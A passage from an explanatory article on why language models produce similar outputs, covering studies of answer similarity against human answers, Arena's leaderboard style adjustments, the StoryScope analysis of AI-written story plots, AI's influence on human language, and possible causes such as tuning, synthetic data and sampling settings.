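Neither study compared the models' answers with human ones. This is a serious gap, because people have called time a river since Heraclitus, and a model that uses the metaphor four times out of five may be exaggerating a human habit or just reproducing it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

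A month later, in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model answers with human ones on a different set of prompts. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, choosing ones that generally had at least three human answers. They then had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer each prompt 50 times.

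| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing the first row with the last is unfair because it compares one model with several people. One person answering the same question 50 times would probably become repetitive too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many users consult the same model but hear from many different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the gap there is 0.093. The models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and the reverse was true in Basque.

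The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, so length could have affected the results. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model and several people barely changed. The gap also remained when they used other embedding models or a simple count of shared four-character sequences. The comparison between different models is fairer but less tested, because they did not report these checks for it. Some human variety is also worth little, since volunteers can differ because they are careless or misread the question.

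Fairly good evidence supports the narrower claim that a model asked the same open-ended question again tends to give a similar answer, more often than the shared topic alone would explain. Different models also probably resemble each other more than different people do. The stronger claim that models produce only one or two ideas is true for some prompts, such as the metaphor about time, but not in general.

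### What the Arena leaderboard adjusts for

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, offers a different kind of evidence, about what users reward. Like Compar:IA, it collects users' votes between two anonymous answers, and it ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to them. In 2024 its researchers began to estimate how much of a model's ranking came from style. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, they added style to the formula:

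P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + w × style difference)))

The weight w is estimated from the votes along with the models' strengths. This is possible because a model's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. For length, the style difference is

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. The formula has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

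Suppose two models are equally strong, but A's answers are always twice as long as B's, which gives a difference of 0.33. If w were 0.6, A would win 55% of the votes. The ordinary formula would count this as a strength advantage of 0.2 for A, while the adjusted one would attribute it to length. But if A's answers were longer because they were more complete, the adjustment would remove an advantage that A deserved. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept this limitation and call their analysis observational.

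Length had a far larger effect than headers, bold text or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

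An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models whose rankings fell under the extended adjustment, so part of its ranking was associated with its style. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Neither source describes how Meta tuned the model, which was not the version it released to the public. The episode shows that companies have an incentive to tune models for people's preferences, but not what the tuning did to this one.

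Arena still adjusts for style, and its *FAQ* gives this as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry formula, which is easy to extend. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the ranking for web-search answers has defaulted to the formula without this adjustment since August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena also began correcting some votes for a preference for the answer on the left, and for an advantage that models gained when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls for length, formatting and loading time on a rival leaderboard.

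Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two additions from July 2026 that could have opposite effects on how much style counts. One ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by votes, so a persuasive style should count for less. The other ranks them with reward models built from millions of users' preferences. These reward models could learn users' taste for length and formatting unless their developers correct for it.

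Adjusting a ranking for style changes only which models look best. Companies can still train their models on preferences that haven't been adjusted for style, and a company that wants users' votes has a reason to give them the style they like.

### Plots in 51,336 AI stories

Fiction can show whether models are formulaic in more than their wording. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to work out a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI, then wrote stories to the same prompts. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator spells out the theme.

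| Narrative choice | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion conveyed through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Direct address to the reader | 7% | 28% |

A classifier using only narrative choices could tell human from AI stories with a score of 93.2%, on a measure that gives both groups equal weight. A classifier using the text itself scored 99.9%, so wording identifies AI stories more reliably than narrative choices do. But wording is easier to change. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit clichés and overwritten passages out of 278 of its own stories, the score based on narrative choices fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

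These scores show that AI stories are recognisable, but not how much they vary. Russell and colleagues measured variety separately and found that human stories lay about a fifth farther from the human average than a typical model's stories lay from that model's average. They also found that the human story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The 57.8% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because they judged how unusual a story was by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and five-sixths of the stories in the collection were by AI.

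The comparison also favored the human side, which consisted of thousands of published stories by many authors, while each model was in effect a single author writing to order. A comparison with 10,000 stories by one prolific novelist would look different. The prompts may matter too. *StoryScope* controls for them by giving every model the same ones, but if a prompt calls for a child narrator, agreement between models on the narrator only shows that they followed instructions. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) addresses this problem by checking which features each prompt makes relevant, and compares *StoryScope*'s labels with a person's coding of the stories.

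Claude's plots escalated less than any other source's, and GPT used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi were much harder to tell apart.

A clear theme, a single plot and a hero who solves the problem are easy for a grader to recognise and reward, so grading may have encouraged them. *StoryScope* can't test this because it includes no versions of the models from before their later training, and the companies have not published the graders they used on fiction.

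### People's own writing since ChatGPT

If models share a style, people who use them and read their output may pick it up. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* reports a University of Southern California study that found variety in writing style dropped sharply in scientific journals, local news and social media after ChatGPT's release. People presumably wrote some of those texts with a chatbot's help, so the drop could come from the AI text, while writing done without AI stayed as varied as before.

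Speech avoids part of this problem. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined 740,249 hours of recordings, including conversational podcasts and academic talks, and found that people were using more words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous." Podcast conversations are rarely scripted, so the speakers had probably absorbed the words themselves. But more use of a few formerly rare words doesn't mean that speech has become less varied.

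Tom Juzek, whose experiments with raters traced some of these words to people's preferences, is more cautious. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, he says that causation is very hard to prove and that ordinary language change is another possible explanation. He worries that language will become more uniform but thinks the evidence is still lacking. His raters also tended to avoid versions with "delve" and "nuanced," perhaps because those words had become notorious. If so, people can come to dislike a habit once they recognise it, and graders trained on their preferences can learn to penalise it.

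### Other causes of a common style

Models could resemble each other without any grader having wanted it, because they learn from much the same human writing, which already compares time to a river. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Measurements on the open model Tulu showed that its poems were far more varied before the later stages of training than after them. Juzek and his colleague Zina Ward found a similar difference in vocabulary. They cut scientific abstracts in half and had two versions of a small Llama model write the endings, one with only its original training and one tuned to follow instructions. Comparing these with the real endings helped them identify words that the tuned model favoured. Both versions had learned from the same text, so a difference between them must come from the tuning, though not necessarily from human feedback, since tuning also includes imitation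 of examples. Pretraining may make one metaphor the most common, and later training may make models use it even more often.

Shared synthetic data is harder to rule out. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, either on purpose or because the web is full of it. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases, but the companies' data is private. Synthetic data also makes it harder to separate the effect of grading from other explanations. If raters at one company reward a phrase, and another company trains on the resulting text, the second model will learn the phrase even if its own graders don't prefer it. The goblins spread this way within OpenAI, from rewarded outputs to fine-tuning examples.

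System prompts affect what ordinary users see, as the Nerdy personality did. But they are a poor explanation for the similarity in Davey and colleagues' study, because the researchers ran open-weight models without a company's product instructions. Sampling settings may have contributed more. Both that study and Jiang and colleagues' study used a common setting that, at each step, discards the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability. This prevents the models from generating some unusual answers.

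Greater skill may also cause some of the similarity. Davey and colleagues found that the gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model could translate into well. A model that is weak in Basque produces errors and odd phrases, which count as variety, while a competent model gives the standard good answer each time.

Davey and colleagues also noticed that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers than the others, and speculated that their developers had steered them less heavily after pretraining. The comparison can't show whether this is the reason, because the model families also differ in their data and design. Researchers could test the idea better with Tulu, by giving the version saved at each stage of its training the same 390 prompts and seeing when the answers become more alike than people's.
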